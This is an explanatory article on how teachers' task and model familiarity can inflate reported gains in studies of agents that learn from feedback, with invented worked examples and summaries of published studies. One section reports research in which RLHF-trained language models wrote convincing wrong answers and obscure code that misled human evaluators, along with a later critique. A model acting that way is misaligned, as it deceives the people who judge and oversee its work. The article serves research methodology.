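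| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*: students with language expertise and online workers without it | Task: knowledge of linguistics | Correct labels | 11.8 points | The groups may also have differed in attention |
| Dandekar and colleagues: people who saw the car crash and people who saw it drive well | Model: the car's driving ability | Preference for cautious driving | Small (Cliff's delta = 0.31) | p = 0.015, 46 people per group |
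| Kulesza and colleagues: 30 people with an extra lesson and 32 without | Model: how the recommender worked | Satisfaction with playlists | No significant difference | p = 0.129 |

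## How can a knowledgeable teacher inflate a reported result?

A paper reports the gain that its own teachers obtained, but readers usually want to know what gain the target users would obtain. Familiarity bias is the difference between the two. To calculate it, let Y(m, g) be the average success rate of method m when people from group g teach the agent. The study's teachers are s, the target users are t, and b is the baseline with which the paper compares its method. Then

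familiarity bias = [Y(m, s) − Y(b, s)] − [Y(m, t) − Y(b, t)]

A positive result means that the paper overstates the gain for target users, and a negative result means that it understates the gain.

Suppose the study's teachers do k points better than target users with every method. If they teach with both m and b, then Y(m, s) and Y(b, s) both include k, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The paper's success rates are k points too high for target users, but the difference between the methods is correct.

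This protection disappears if the baseline has no teacher. Boukhelifa and colleagues list comparing a system with and without human feedback as one way to evaluate interactive learning. An agent that works alone scores the same whoever the teachers are, so Y(b, s) equals Y(b, t), the formula reduces to Y(m, s) − Y(m, t), and all k points count towards the method's gain.

Even when both methods are tested with the same teachers, the comparison is biased if the teachers' knowledge helps one method more than the other. This is called a teacher-by-method interaction.

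### An invented example with two methods

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a household agent completes 40% of its tasks without feedback. Method A passes the teacher's comment to the agent word for word. Method B first asks the teacher what the comment means, which uses up some of the agent's limited turns. These questions waste turns when an expert writes comments the agent can already follow, but the agent needs them when a non-expert writes something like "that's not clean."

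| Teachers | No feedback | Method A | Method B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Non-experts | 40% | 48% | 55% | −7 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 22 points | 7 points | 15 points |

With expert teachers, A raises success by 30 points and B by 22, so the paper recommends A. With non-expert teachers, A raises success by only 8 points and B by 15. If the target users are non-experts, the familiarity bias is therefore 22 points for A and 7 for B. The 15-point difference between these biases is the interaction, and it is large enough to reverse the ranking, so the paper's readers would do better with B.

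If the teacher's knowledge added 22 points to the scores of both methods, non-experts would score 48% with A and 40% with B. A's reported 8-point lead would then be correct, but the reported gains of both methods over the agent working alone would still be too high, and B would give non-experts no gain.

The better choice can also depend on the share of target users who are experts. If that share is p, A's average lead over B is 8p − 7(1 − p), which is zero when p is 7/15, so B is better if fewer than about 47% of the users are experts.

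An interaction between method and expertise doesn't always mean that one method suits experts better. If expertise triples the odds of success with any method, a method that succeeds 50% of the time with target users will succeed 75% of the time with experts, while one that succeeds 80% of the time will rise to 92%. The lead shrinks from 30 points to 17 because the better method had less room to improve. This effect cannot reverse the ranking of the methods.

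### Better feedback and extra effort

Experts can raise Y(m, s) by giving better feedback. This improvement is real, and the paper is wrong only if it attributes it to the method alone. A company that trains its customers to give the same feedback might reproduce the result.

Study familiarity can inflate a result in a way that such training would not reproduce. When method A is under test, a teacher who invented it may read the agent's logs more carefully or think longer about each comment. Psychologists have studied a similar influence, called the expectancy effect, since the 1960s. Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, reviewed 345 experiments and describe the effect as a tendency for experimenters to get the results they expect because their expectations help shape what their subjects do. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human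 Performance Research*, report an average effect size of r = 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation in results.

Some of these experiments resemble agent training because the subjects were animals that had to learn a task. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes two experiments in which students trained rats they believed came from either a bright or a dull line. In an experiment of this kind, Rosenthal gave each of 12 psychology students five rats of the same strain. In both experiments in the 1963 paper, the rats learned better when students expected them to be bright (p = 0.01 and p = 0.02). The students with supposedly dull rats got poor results even though they wanted their animals to learn well so that they could move on to the next exercise. When the researchers revealed the deception after one of the experiments, these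 students agreed that the other group had been gullible but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

A teacher's expectations can influence a software agent in fewer ways than a student's can influence a rat. A student can handle a rat gently or roughly, but an agent in a text environment receives only messages or button presses, so expectations can affect it only by changing the content, timing or number of those signals. The effect might therefore be weaker in agent training, and we cannot infer its size there from the experiments with rats.

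Early results may strengthen an expectation. Rosenthal reports an experiment in which 12 experimenters asked people to rate photographs. For some experimenters, the first two participants were accomplices who gave the expected ratings, while for others the accomplices gave unexpected ones. Experimenters who first got the expected ratings also got ratings closer to their expectations from later participants, who knew nothing of the plan. An author whose method does better in the first few sessions might similarly teach with more enthusiasm in the rest.

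The bias can also work against the hypothesis. The median correlation between what experimenters expected and what they found was 0.43 among those with no special incentive, but −0.21 among those given a larger incentive or more explicit instructions to bias the results. Rosenthal suggests that some of the second group resisted the pressure and overcorrected. An author anxious to be fair could likewise put too much effort into teaching with the competing method.

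Replacing the author with a colleague doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the colleague may have heard for months which method is supposed to win. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* lists using a fellow student as a participant among its examples of insufficient blinding, meaning that people know too much about the experiment. New methods are especially vulnerable to this bias because, as Harris and Rosenthal point out, the first people to study a technique are usually its creators or supporters, who have high hopes for it.

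If the teacher chooses which method to use for each task, the favoured method can also get easier tasks. Such choices may matter a lot. *Stop Fooling Yourself!* describes a review of animal experiments on multiple sclerosis in which the average reported effect was twice as large in studies that did not assign animals to groups at random as in studies that did.

### A method that fits its author

Authors usually teach an agent many times before the published experiment. When a comment fails, an author can change the comment or change the software. After a few months, the method may work very well with that one person's habits. For example, if the author always writes "go back and rinse it", the agent's instructions may come to include an explanation of "go back", which doesn't help a newcomer who writes "undo that".

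The paper may not mention this process at all. Boukhelifa and colleagues, writing about systems that evolve solutions with a person's help, call the designers' part a hidden role. Designers set the default values and decide what the algorithm should optimise, and their previous experience influences these decisions. Designers of language agents make similar choices when they write prompts and choose settings. Arumugam and colleagues likewise matched the assumed reaction time in Deep COACH to that of their own trainers.

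When an author has spent months adjusting a method to their own feedback, the choice of teacher is likely to interact with the choice of method, because a competing method usually has not been adjusted to the same person for as long. The author's feedback would then favour their own method even if they put equal effort into both during the experiment.

A teacher's improvement can also be mistaken for the agent's. Rosenthal mentions that the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had doubts about experiments in which each generation of mice seemed to learn faster than the last. Pavlov suggested that the experimenter had become better at teaching them. Similarly, if an author tests version 1 of an agent in January and version 5 in June, some of the gain may come from the author having become a better teacher.

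### Restarted sessions

Restarting a session is legitimate if, for example, the chat window freezes, because the session then provides little evidence about the method. But an author who controls the computer can also restart a session because the agent is doing badly, perhaps sincerely believing that the software is malfunctioning. A recruited teacher with a fixed appointment has fewer opportunities to do this.

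Even occasional restarts can raise a success rate. In the invented example, non-experts succeed with method B in 55% of sessions. If the experimenter reran one in five failed sessions and reported only the second result, the rate would rise to about 60%. Rerunning every failed session once would raise it to about 80%, with no improvement in the method or the feedback. Retries that are part of the method are different because every teacher gets them and the reported results include them.

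The risk of inflating a result is greatest when the experimenter can see which method is ahead. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes two habits, stopping data collection as soon as the results become significant and selectively excluding extreme values. Both are much harder for researchers who do not know which data belong to which group.

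### When the teacher also judges success

If the teacher decides whether the agent succeeded, the teacher's expectations can change the score even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. For example, a teacher might count a mug with a faint coffee stain as clean only if the agent that washed it was trained with the teacher's own method rather than a competing one. The users in the robot experiment by Liang and colleagues judged their own sessions, but they did not know which model they were teaching.

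*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results of C-Bouton Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* directly demonstrates, in neuroscience, that an experimenter's knowledge can bias a measurement. One experimenter measured nerve-cell structures in slices from healthy mice and from mice with a disease mutation, without knowing which mice the slices came from, and found no significant difference. When the same person analysed a larger set that included those slices, this time knowing the group, the structures appeared about 20% smaller in the diseased mice (p = 0.0017). The experimenter did not know that the test was about blinding. With only one experimenter, the study cannot show how common this bias is.

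Larger comparisons also find a bias, usually a smaller one. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of medical trials. Its most direct evidence comes from 83 trials that each had both assessors who knew the patients' treatments and assessors who did not. The ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92), where a value below 1 means the assessors who knew the treatment overestimated its benefit. If a method made no difference and half of all attempts succeeded, a bias of this size would make the method look about 4 percentage points better.

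Results may vary between studies partly because some outcomes leave the judge more room for interpretation. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, blinding assessors made almost no difference when researchers analysed objective and subjective outcomes together (ratio 1.01). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.64, which would make the useless method look about 11 points better. That estimate comes from a single study and has a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96). Pitre and colleagues also found similar results when they restricted their analysis to subjective outcomes, so the contrast is not firmly established.

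Outside medicine, Holman and colleagues compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The non-blind studies reported effects about 27% larger on average and had the larger effect in 63% of the pairs. The paired studies may have differed in other ways, so blinding might not explain the whole difference.

An automatic check, such as the one in ALFWorld, keeps the teacher's opinion out of the score, but a teacher can still raise the score by putting more effort into teaching a method they favour.

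### Non-experts can inflate results too

A non-expert who judges success may approve work that an expert would reject. Let p be the true success rate and f the share of failures that the judge accepts. If the judge never rejects correct work,

reported success = p + (1 − p) · f

In the invented example, using non-experts removes the bias from the teacher's familiarity with the agent but introduces another if they misjudge whether it succeeded. The true success rates with non-experts are 48% for A and 55% for B. Suppose these users mistake 30% of B's failures for successes but 48% of A's, because A's mistakes look more convincing. They would then report about 73% success for A and 69% for B, so A would again appear better. If an automatic check scored the agent without feedback at 40%, A's reported gain would be 33 points, higher than the 30 points measured with experts.

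In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning to answer questions about long passages and write programs. For the questions, the reward came from two models that imitated human judgements, one built for this task and one for chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that human evaluators wrote.

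People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers with experience of such tasks judged the answers to the passage questions and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The researchers knew the correct answers and calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

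| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

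Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results do not show that experts would have been harder to fool. The evaluators had relevant skills but too little time to carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The researchers warn that developers who check only a few examples could also be misled. An expert's hurried judgment of success therefore calls for as much caution as a non-expert's.

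Later work casts doubt on the explanation for this behavior. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. The code also cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

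Chandna and colleagues reran the passage questions with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but not all of the difference between the original and new results. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

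*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in popular training software and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not overturn the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. That finding concerns the answers the evaluators saw, not how the models learned to write them. The study also used small models from 2023, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for current agents. In experiments on feedback, a rise in users' approval is still not enough to show a rise in success.

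### When experts are the right teachers

If the target users are experts, s and t are the same kind of people and the familiarity bias may be close to zero. A hospital that wants radiologists to teach an image-reading agent should test it with radiologists. Testing it with students instead would make the result less relevant and probably too low.

Boukhelifa and colleagues followed this principle when they tested EvoGraphDice, a tool that learns which views of a dataset a person finds interesting. They recruited specialists from several disciplines, who brought their own data and research questions. The specialists first practised on a game, then used the tool to show something they already knew about their data, and finally explored a new question. The first two tasks gave them some model familiarity before the most important part of the test, much as a training session would for a real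 customer.

Experts who take part in a study can differ from other experts in their field. The EvoGraphDice team also included a specialist who explored complex data every day and helped design and evaluate the tool. Such a person is as familiar with the task as the target users but knows far more about the system and the experiment. If she had been the only teacher, the result could have overstated how well the tool would work even for her colleagues.

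Expert teachers are also appropriate when the goal is to learn how much a method could achieve. Lee and colleagues, for example, used an expert annotator to explore the upper limit of their method's gains.

If experts reach 70% with method A, then A can achieve at least 70% with the right teacher, and someone else might achieve more. That 70% is a ceiling for target users only if extra knowledge never makes a teacher worse. This assumption is often plausible, but in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers taught better than a program that knew a perfect strategy.

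In the invented example, a careful paper could conclude that A raised success from 40% to 70%, and beat B by 8 points, when the feedback came from people who knew the task and the model. The claim that A "improves agents by 30 points" omits that 22 of those points depend on having such teachers. Recommending A over B to ordinary customers would require results from people like those customers.

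## How much of the gain would occur without the teacher's knowledge?

An agent with ten attempts has ten chances to succeed, whether or not anyone comments on its mistakes. Suppose that on each attempt, a household agent has a 20% chance of completing any task in the easier half of its set and no chance of completing the others. It would complete 10% of all tasks on the first attempt and about 45% within ten, without learning anything. An agent can also improve by fixing its format, for example when the checking program could not read a correct answer, or by spending more computation on a problem as it works through its previous answer again.

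The retry baseline, the agent's success rate when it gets the same number of attempts but no informative feedback, captures all these effects. Subtracting it from the success rate with feedback leaves the feedback-specific gain.

This subtraction also limits how large the familiarity bias can be. If the household agent reaches 60% within ten attempts with an expert's feedback, only 15 points depend on that feedback. With target users whose comments are useless but harmless, the agent would still reach 45%, so the bias is at most 15 points unless their comments make the agent do worse than no feedback would.

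Comments can lower an agent's success, at least when the agent writes them for itself. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents six attempts at tasks on small web pages and in a simulated online shop. Some agents started every attempt afresh, while others received notes they had written about their earlier failures. None of the three existing note-writing methods beat starting afresh in all six combinations of model and task set. One method raised a model's success in the shop from 39% to 55%, while another lowered a different model's success there from 50% to 39%. Bai and colleagues suggest that an incomplete account of a failure can keep an agent on the wrong approach, while a fresh attempt may find a better one. In a separate test in ALFWorld, agents completed 76.1% of tasks with notes and 74.6% without. The agents with notes completed 15 tasks that the others failed,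 but failed 13 that the others completed.

### Thirteen models as students and teachers

To find out what a separate teacher adds, Cupiał and colleagues, in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had thirteen language models teach one another. The models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each served as both student and teacher, which gave 169 pairs on each of four task sets:

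- Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level mathematics problems.
- Codeforces, which contains programming contest problems.
- Linguini, a set of linguistic puzzles that test whether a model can learn new rules.
- ARC-AGI-1, in which a model sees a few examples of how one grid turns into another and has to infer the rule.

A student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a program checked its answers. After a wrong answer, the teacher pointed out the most important mistake but was told not to reveal the final answer. Teachers in the main experiment did not know the answers, but they saw test results on Codeforces and a report of what was wrong with the student's grid on ARC-AGI-1.

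In the retry baseline, the student saw its previous attempt and an instruction to produce a corrected solution. That instruction implies the attempt was wrong, so even the baseline gives the student a little information. In the self-feedback condition, the same model was both student and teacher. The "best teacher" for each student was whichever of the thirteen models brought it to its highest success rate. The table shows average success after ten attempts, with the rise since the first attempt in brackets. The last two columns show success with feedback minus the retry baseline.

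| Task set | Retry baseline | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Feedback-specific gain, self-feedback | Feedback-specific gain, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) | 4.7 points | 16.6 points |
| Codeforces | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 4.2 points | 15.9 points |
| Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 0.6 points | 9.6 points |
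| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) | 8.7 points | 15.0 points |

Retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students achieved with their best teachers. A paper that attributed the whole gain to feedback would therefore report roughly twice feedback's actual effect. With self-feedback, retrying accounted for 68% to 84% of the gain. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen students did worse with their own feedback than with none.

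The ARC-AGI-1 figures need some caution because starting scores differed between runs. On its first attempt, before any feedback, one student, Gemma4-31B, solved 10.5% of the problems in the retry runs but more than 53% in the other runs. Comparing improvements instead of final scores reduces the best teachers' advantage on this task set from 15.0 to 11.5 points. On the other three task sets, it changes the advantage by less than 2 points.

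Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results also overstates how good that teacher is. Even if all thirteen were equally good, the one with the highest score would appear up to about 4 points better than average by luck. A company that recruits teachers has to choose them before seeing their results.

The averages combine students with very different gains. On Omni-MATH, Llama-8B reached 51.8% with the best teacher, compared with a retry baseline of 24.6%, while GPT-OSS-120B reached only 69.7%, compared with 67.8%. The second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the total rise with feedback, so even a study that allows only two attempts needs a retry baseline.

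### Does the student or the teacher matter more?

Cupiał and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in gains across teacher-student pairs they could predict from the student's identity alone, and how much from the teacher's. They also compared teachers of the same student, two at a time, and counted how often the one that solved fewer problems on its own first attempt got better results.

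| Task set | Variation explained by student | Variation explained by teacher | Average gap between a student's best and worst teachers | How often the weaker solver taught better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 86% | 9% | 15.8 points | 41% |
| Codeforces | 83% | 10% | 16.3 points | 30% |
| Linguini | 80% | 13% | 11.7 points | 33% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96% | 1% | 9.0 points | 35% |

The student's large share partly reflects the choice of students, since the biggest had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. If all the students had been similar, the teacher's share would have been larger. In most studies of human feedback, one kind of agent learns from several people, so the gap between a student's best and worst teachers is more relevant. That gap is 9 to 16 points, which is large enough to change a paper's conclusion, although luck inflates it too.

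The weaker solver taught better 30% to 41% of the time. That rate would be 50% if solving ability were unrelated to teaching ability, so solving ability helps but does not reliably predict who teaches better, much as Cruz and colleagues found with their cleaning robots. On Omni-MATH, Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, although it solved only about 24% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with about 55% for GPT-OSS-120B.

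Some of these reversals may come from a poor measure of ability. Gemma4-26B started below a much smaller model from its own family and then gained 26 points by retrying. Its first answers may have failed because of their format or length, in which case its first score understates its mathematical ability.

### Giving the teacher the answer

Human experts differ from novices in many ways besides knowledge, such as patience and skill at explaining. When the teacher is a model, researchers can vary its knowledge alone. Privileged information, which the teacher has and the student lacks, is therefore the closest controlled analogue of task familiarity. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) make the same connection in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, where the teacher's private knowledge, as they formally define it, can stand for what a human user knows.

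Cupiał and colleagues tested the effect of privileged information with four Gemma 4 models, using each as both teacher and student. The table gives the average success rate over the ten attempts, so students that solve problems earlier score higher.

| Task set | What the informed teacher received | Uninformed teacher | Informed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | Answer | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Omni-MATH | Answer | 42.8% | 47.5% |
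| ARC-AGI-1 | Answer | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Codeforces | Reference solution | 54.7% | 55.6% |

On Linguini, giving the teacher the answer raised the students' success rate after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. When the same four students retried alone, they averaged 17.5%. The comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in how many earlier turns the models could see, but it suggests that a teacher without the answer added about 2 points and a teacher with it added about 29. Almost all the gain from feedback on these puzzles therefore depended on the teacher knowing the answer.

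The answer helps most when the teacher could not otherwise tell what went wrong. The thirteen models solved only about 4% of the Linguini puzzles on their first attempt, so a teacher without the answer usually could not solve the puzzle either. On Codeforces, every teacher could already see how many tests the student's program had passed and details of the first failure. A reference solution adds little to that, especially because the student's program may take a different approach. Knowing the solution may likewise give a human expert less of an advantage if the software shows every teacher exactly where the agent failed.

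Human experts know much more than the answer, including the reasons for each step and the mistakes beginners make. On Omni-MATH, however, teachers given a full worked solution did no better than those given only the final answer (47.1% and 47.5%). The teachers may have reconstructed the reasoning from the answer, or their students may have been unable to use the extra detail. Because the teachers were models, these experiments show that a teacher's knowledge can produce a gain, but not how large the gain would be with human teachers.

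### Did the teacher simply reveal the answer?

Answer leakage occurs when feedback gives away the solution and the agent copies it. Cupiał and colleagues checked for this by giving another language model the solution, the student's attempt and the teacher's message, and asking whether the message revealed information that made the problem trivial. They checked messages from all the teachers to one student, Gemma4-26B, on Omni-MATH and Linguini. No more than 5% of messages contained a leak. Rates were lowest for teachers without privileged information, and the difference appeared mostly in smaller models.

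Even a 5% leak rate per message could account for the whole gain on Linguini. A student that never succeeds receives nine messages, and if each had an independent 5% chance of revealing the answer, at least one would do so 37% of the time. Uninformed teachers left 80.5% of Linguini problems unsolved. If informed teachers leaked at this rate and students always copied the answer, leakage alone would raise success by about 30 points, more than the 27 points observed. At a rate of 1%, it would raise success by about 7 points. The share of the gain that reflects useful explanation therefore depends heavily on how far the true rate is below 5%.

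Klissarov and colleagues also relied on informed teachers, which had a reference solution or the results of hidden tests. If k is this privileged information and o is the conversation so far, the teacher and the student generate their messages as follows:

teacher's message: u ~ π_T(· | o, k)

student's next attempt: a ~ π_S(· | o, u)

Here π_T and π_S are the rules the teacher and the student use to choose their words. The second line does not include k, so k can reach the student only through the teacher's message, u.

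Klissarov and colleagues instructed the teacher to guide the student without revealing the answer. They then searched the teacher's messages for the solution text and had a language model judge whether the messages paraphrased it. These checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. Even if that is a rate per message, the chance of a leak in nine messages would be less than 3%.

The teacher's size probably explains part of the difference in leakage. Klissarov and colleagues used large commercial models, while some of the teachers in the thirteen-model experiment had only a few billion parameters. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports a similar pattern for hints in several languages. The highest rate of hints containing the exact answer was about 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 2% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Leakage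 was more common in languages with little training data, and in most languages helpful hints almost never contained the answer.

These checks look for messages that reveal the whole answer, so they can miss a teacher that gives it away piece by piece. In household tasks, it is also hard to separate a correction from the solution. A human expert who types "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" corrects the agent but also gives it part of the answer. If the agent then succeeds, that is weak evidence that it could clean the next mug without help.

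Klissarov and colleagues also found that a model can learn to do some of what the teacher does. They trained a student on conversations with an informed teacher and taught it to predict the teacher's comments without seeing k. When the student then commented on its own attempts, without any answers, it did better than when an informed teacher helped it. A system trained this way may benefit from the teacher's knowledge during training but not need it during use.

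### How much does a teacher need to know?

A teacher needs very little knowledge to say that an answer is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this minimal feedback with detailed comments from a model that knew the answer. The final answer was masked wherever it appeared in full. Over ten attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed comments, 26.7 points more than with the message "The answer is wrong!".

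Feedback's advantage over retrying may be smaller for an agent that varies its answers more. Jiang and colleagues set the Llama models to always choose the most likely next word, which leaves little room for a retry to produce something new and may make feedback look better by comparison. In another test, making the models' answers more varied and rejecting repeated ones improved results.

The agent may also fail to use the teacher's knowledge. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had not solved, and attributed 63% to 100% of the failures on each task set to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. If an agent ignores feedback, an expert would get the same result as a novice. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, so newer agents may use feedback better.

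*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much each additional piece of knowledge helps. A model planted an error in a good answer and wrote three comments about it. One said only that the answer was wrong, one identified the problem, and one explained how to fix it. A second model then had one chance to improve the answer.

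| Feedback | Small model: errors fixed | Large model: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| The answer is wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

For the small model, about a third of the total gain came from feedback that something was wrong, which many non-experts could have given. Nearly half came from the final step, feedback on how to fix the problem, which requires the most task familiarity. The large model had less to gain because it found most of the errors without help.

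Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback from real users' conversations with chatbots. The large model resolved 89% of the users' complaints with the feedback and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% and 26%. Most of the large model's successes would therefore probably have occurred without the user's comment. These percentages are uncertain because another model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its agreement with human annotators on the real conversations was weak (κ = 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The users' expertise is also unknown, so the results don't show how much more an expert's comments would have added.

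## How should a study measure the effect of familiarity?

To find out how much an expert's comments add, researchers have to vary the teacher's knowledge and keep the agent, tasks and methods the same. A live study, in which experts and non-experts each teach their own copy of the agent from start to finish, measures the whole effect of familiarity. A replay study measures only the part that comes from the content of the comments, because all the teachers comment on the same recorded failures and each comment goes to an identical copy of the agent.

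### A live study with four groups of teachers

Crossing task familiarity with model familiarity gives four groups. For the household agent, these could be cooks who know the agent, cooks who don't, people who rarely cook but know the agent, and people who know neither cooking nor the agent. Comparing only the first and last groups would not show which kind of familiarity mattered.

Becoming a cook takes years, so researchers have to recruit people who already have task familiarity. They can create model familiarity by giving a randomly chosen half of the cooks and of the non-cooks an hour with the agent and its logs, much as Kulesza and colleagues gave some participants an extra lesson. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who know the agent are also more patient or better writers. Cooks may differ from non-cooks in such ways, so the estimate of task familiarity's effect is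 less certain. An hour of practice teaches people much less about a model than building the agent does. To study knowledge closer to an author's, researchers could recruit engineers who have used the same model in other projects and have no stake in the result.

The study then has six steps:

1. The researchers define the target users, choose the tasks and test what each participant knows.
2. Within each group, software assigns teachers to methods at random, in equal numbers.
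3. Every teacher starts with a fresh copy of the agent and receives tasks at random from the same set.
4. The screen gives the method a neutral name, so teachers do not know which one they are using.
5. An automatic check decides whether the agent succeeded. If a person has to judge, that person sees only the end result and does not know the method or the teacher's group.
6. More copies of the agent attempt the same tasks without informative feedback, to provide the retry baseline.

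Liang and colleagues hid the model from their users in a similar way. A method that behaves differently, for example by asking questions, is harder to hide, but researchers can still avoid saying which method they invented and ask teachers afterwards to guess which it was.

The choice of tasks can hide an effect of familiarity. In *More than a Judge* (2026), people who had received an AI agent's feedback on their software tests later wrote tests for an online shop. Their tests were clearer than those of people without earlier feedback but did not cover the requirements significantly better. The researchers explain this by saying that everyone already knew how online shops work. A task such as washing a mug could similarly hide a difference between cooks and non-cooks, so a study should also include tasks that cooks understand better, such as caring for cast iron.

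The following numbers extend the invented example of Method A, which passes comments on word for word, and Method B, which asks the teacher what a comment means.

| Teachers know | Method A | Method B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task nor model | 48% | 55% | −7 points |
| Task only | 58% | 59% | −1 point |
| Model only | 53% | 56% | −3 points |
| Task and model | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

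With Method A, task familiarity alone adds 10 points and model familiarity alone adds 5, but together they add 22. A cook who knows the agent can both spot the mistake and word the correction so that the agent follows it. Method A is better only with teachers who have both kinds of familiarity, so Method B would do better in a study with cooks who had never used the agent, or with engineers who couldn't cook.

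### A replay study with recorded failures

In a replay study, researchers first let the agent attempt the tasks and save what they need to restart it at each failure, including its context, its memory and the state of the kitchen. Experts and non-experts watch the recordings and write comments. Software then restores the saved moment, inserts one comment and lets the agent continue. A language model's output is partly random, so the same comment may work once and fail the next time. Researchers therefore test each comment on several copies of the agent. They also run copies without a comment for comparison, and they check whether any comments give away the answer.

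*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) describes a human study with some of these features. Twenty university students each taught two learning algorithms, and for each student both algorithms started from the same point. The researchers also replaced the human teacher with a random one to see whether the better algorithm still had an advantage. A replay study could add a similar control by giving some copies a comment that the same teacher wrote about a different failure. If these mismatched comments help as much as the matching ones, the content of the comments does not explain the gain.

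Because both groups comment on the same failures, experts cannot look better by receiving easier ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which human and AI reviewers assessed the same scientific papers. Differences between papers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the outcomes. If failures differed as much, and each group wrote one comment per failure, using the same failures for both groups would reduce the variance of the difference between the groups by about a quarter.

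Researchers can also reuse the same comments with several methods, or with a later model, without recruiting anyone again. This doesn't work for a method like B, which needs a teacher to answer its questions.

A replay study misses the teacher's influence on which failures occur. Let d(f) be the share of failures that are of kind f, and q(f) the probability that a teacher's comment repairs that kind. The share of failures that the teacher repairs is then

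repair rate = Σ d(f) · q(f)

A live study should compare overall success instead of repair rates, because teaching can change the mix of failures left to repair. Suppose experts repair 90% of wording mistakes and 50% of planning mistakes, while non-experts repair 70% and 30%. If 80% of the recorded failures are wording mistakes, experts repair 82% of all failures and non-experts repair 62%. In live teaching, an expert's agent may soon stop making most wording mistakes, so that they make up only 40% of its remaining failures. The expert's repair rate would then fall to 66%, only 4 points above that of non-experts whose agents still make the original mix of mistakes, even though the expert is just as good as before and the agent fails less often.

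Researchers can reduce this problem by recording failures at several stages from agents taught by experts and by non-experts. They should also include successful attempts and allow teachers to say nothing. Otherwise, teachers will know that something went wrong in every recording, and the study cannot measure which teachers would have noticed. Teachers in a replay study also cannot see a comment fail and then reword it.

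### Measuring the feedback

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) measured the accuracy of advice directly. Twenty students without machine-learning experience taught an agent to solve Mountain Car. Ten judged the agent's last action, and the other ten suggested its next one. The best action in each situation is known, so the researchers could calculate how often the advice was right. Suggestions were about twice as accurate as judgements.

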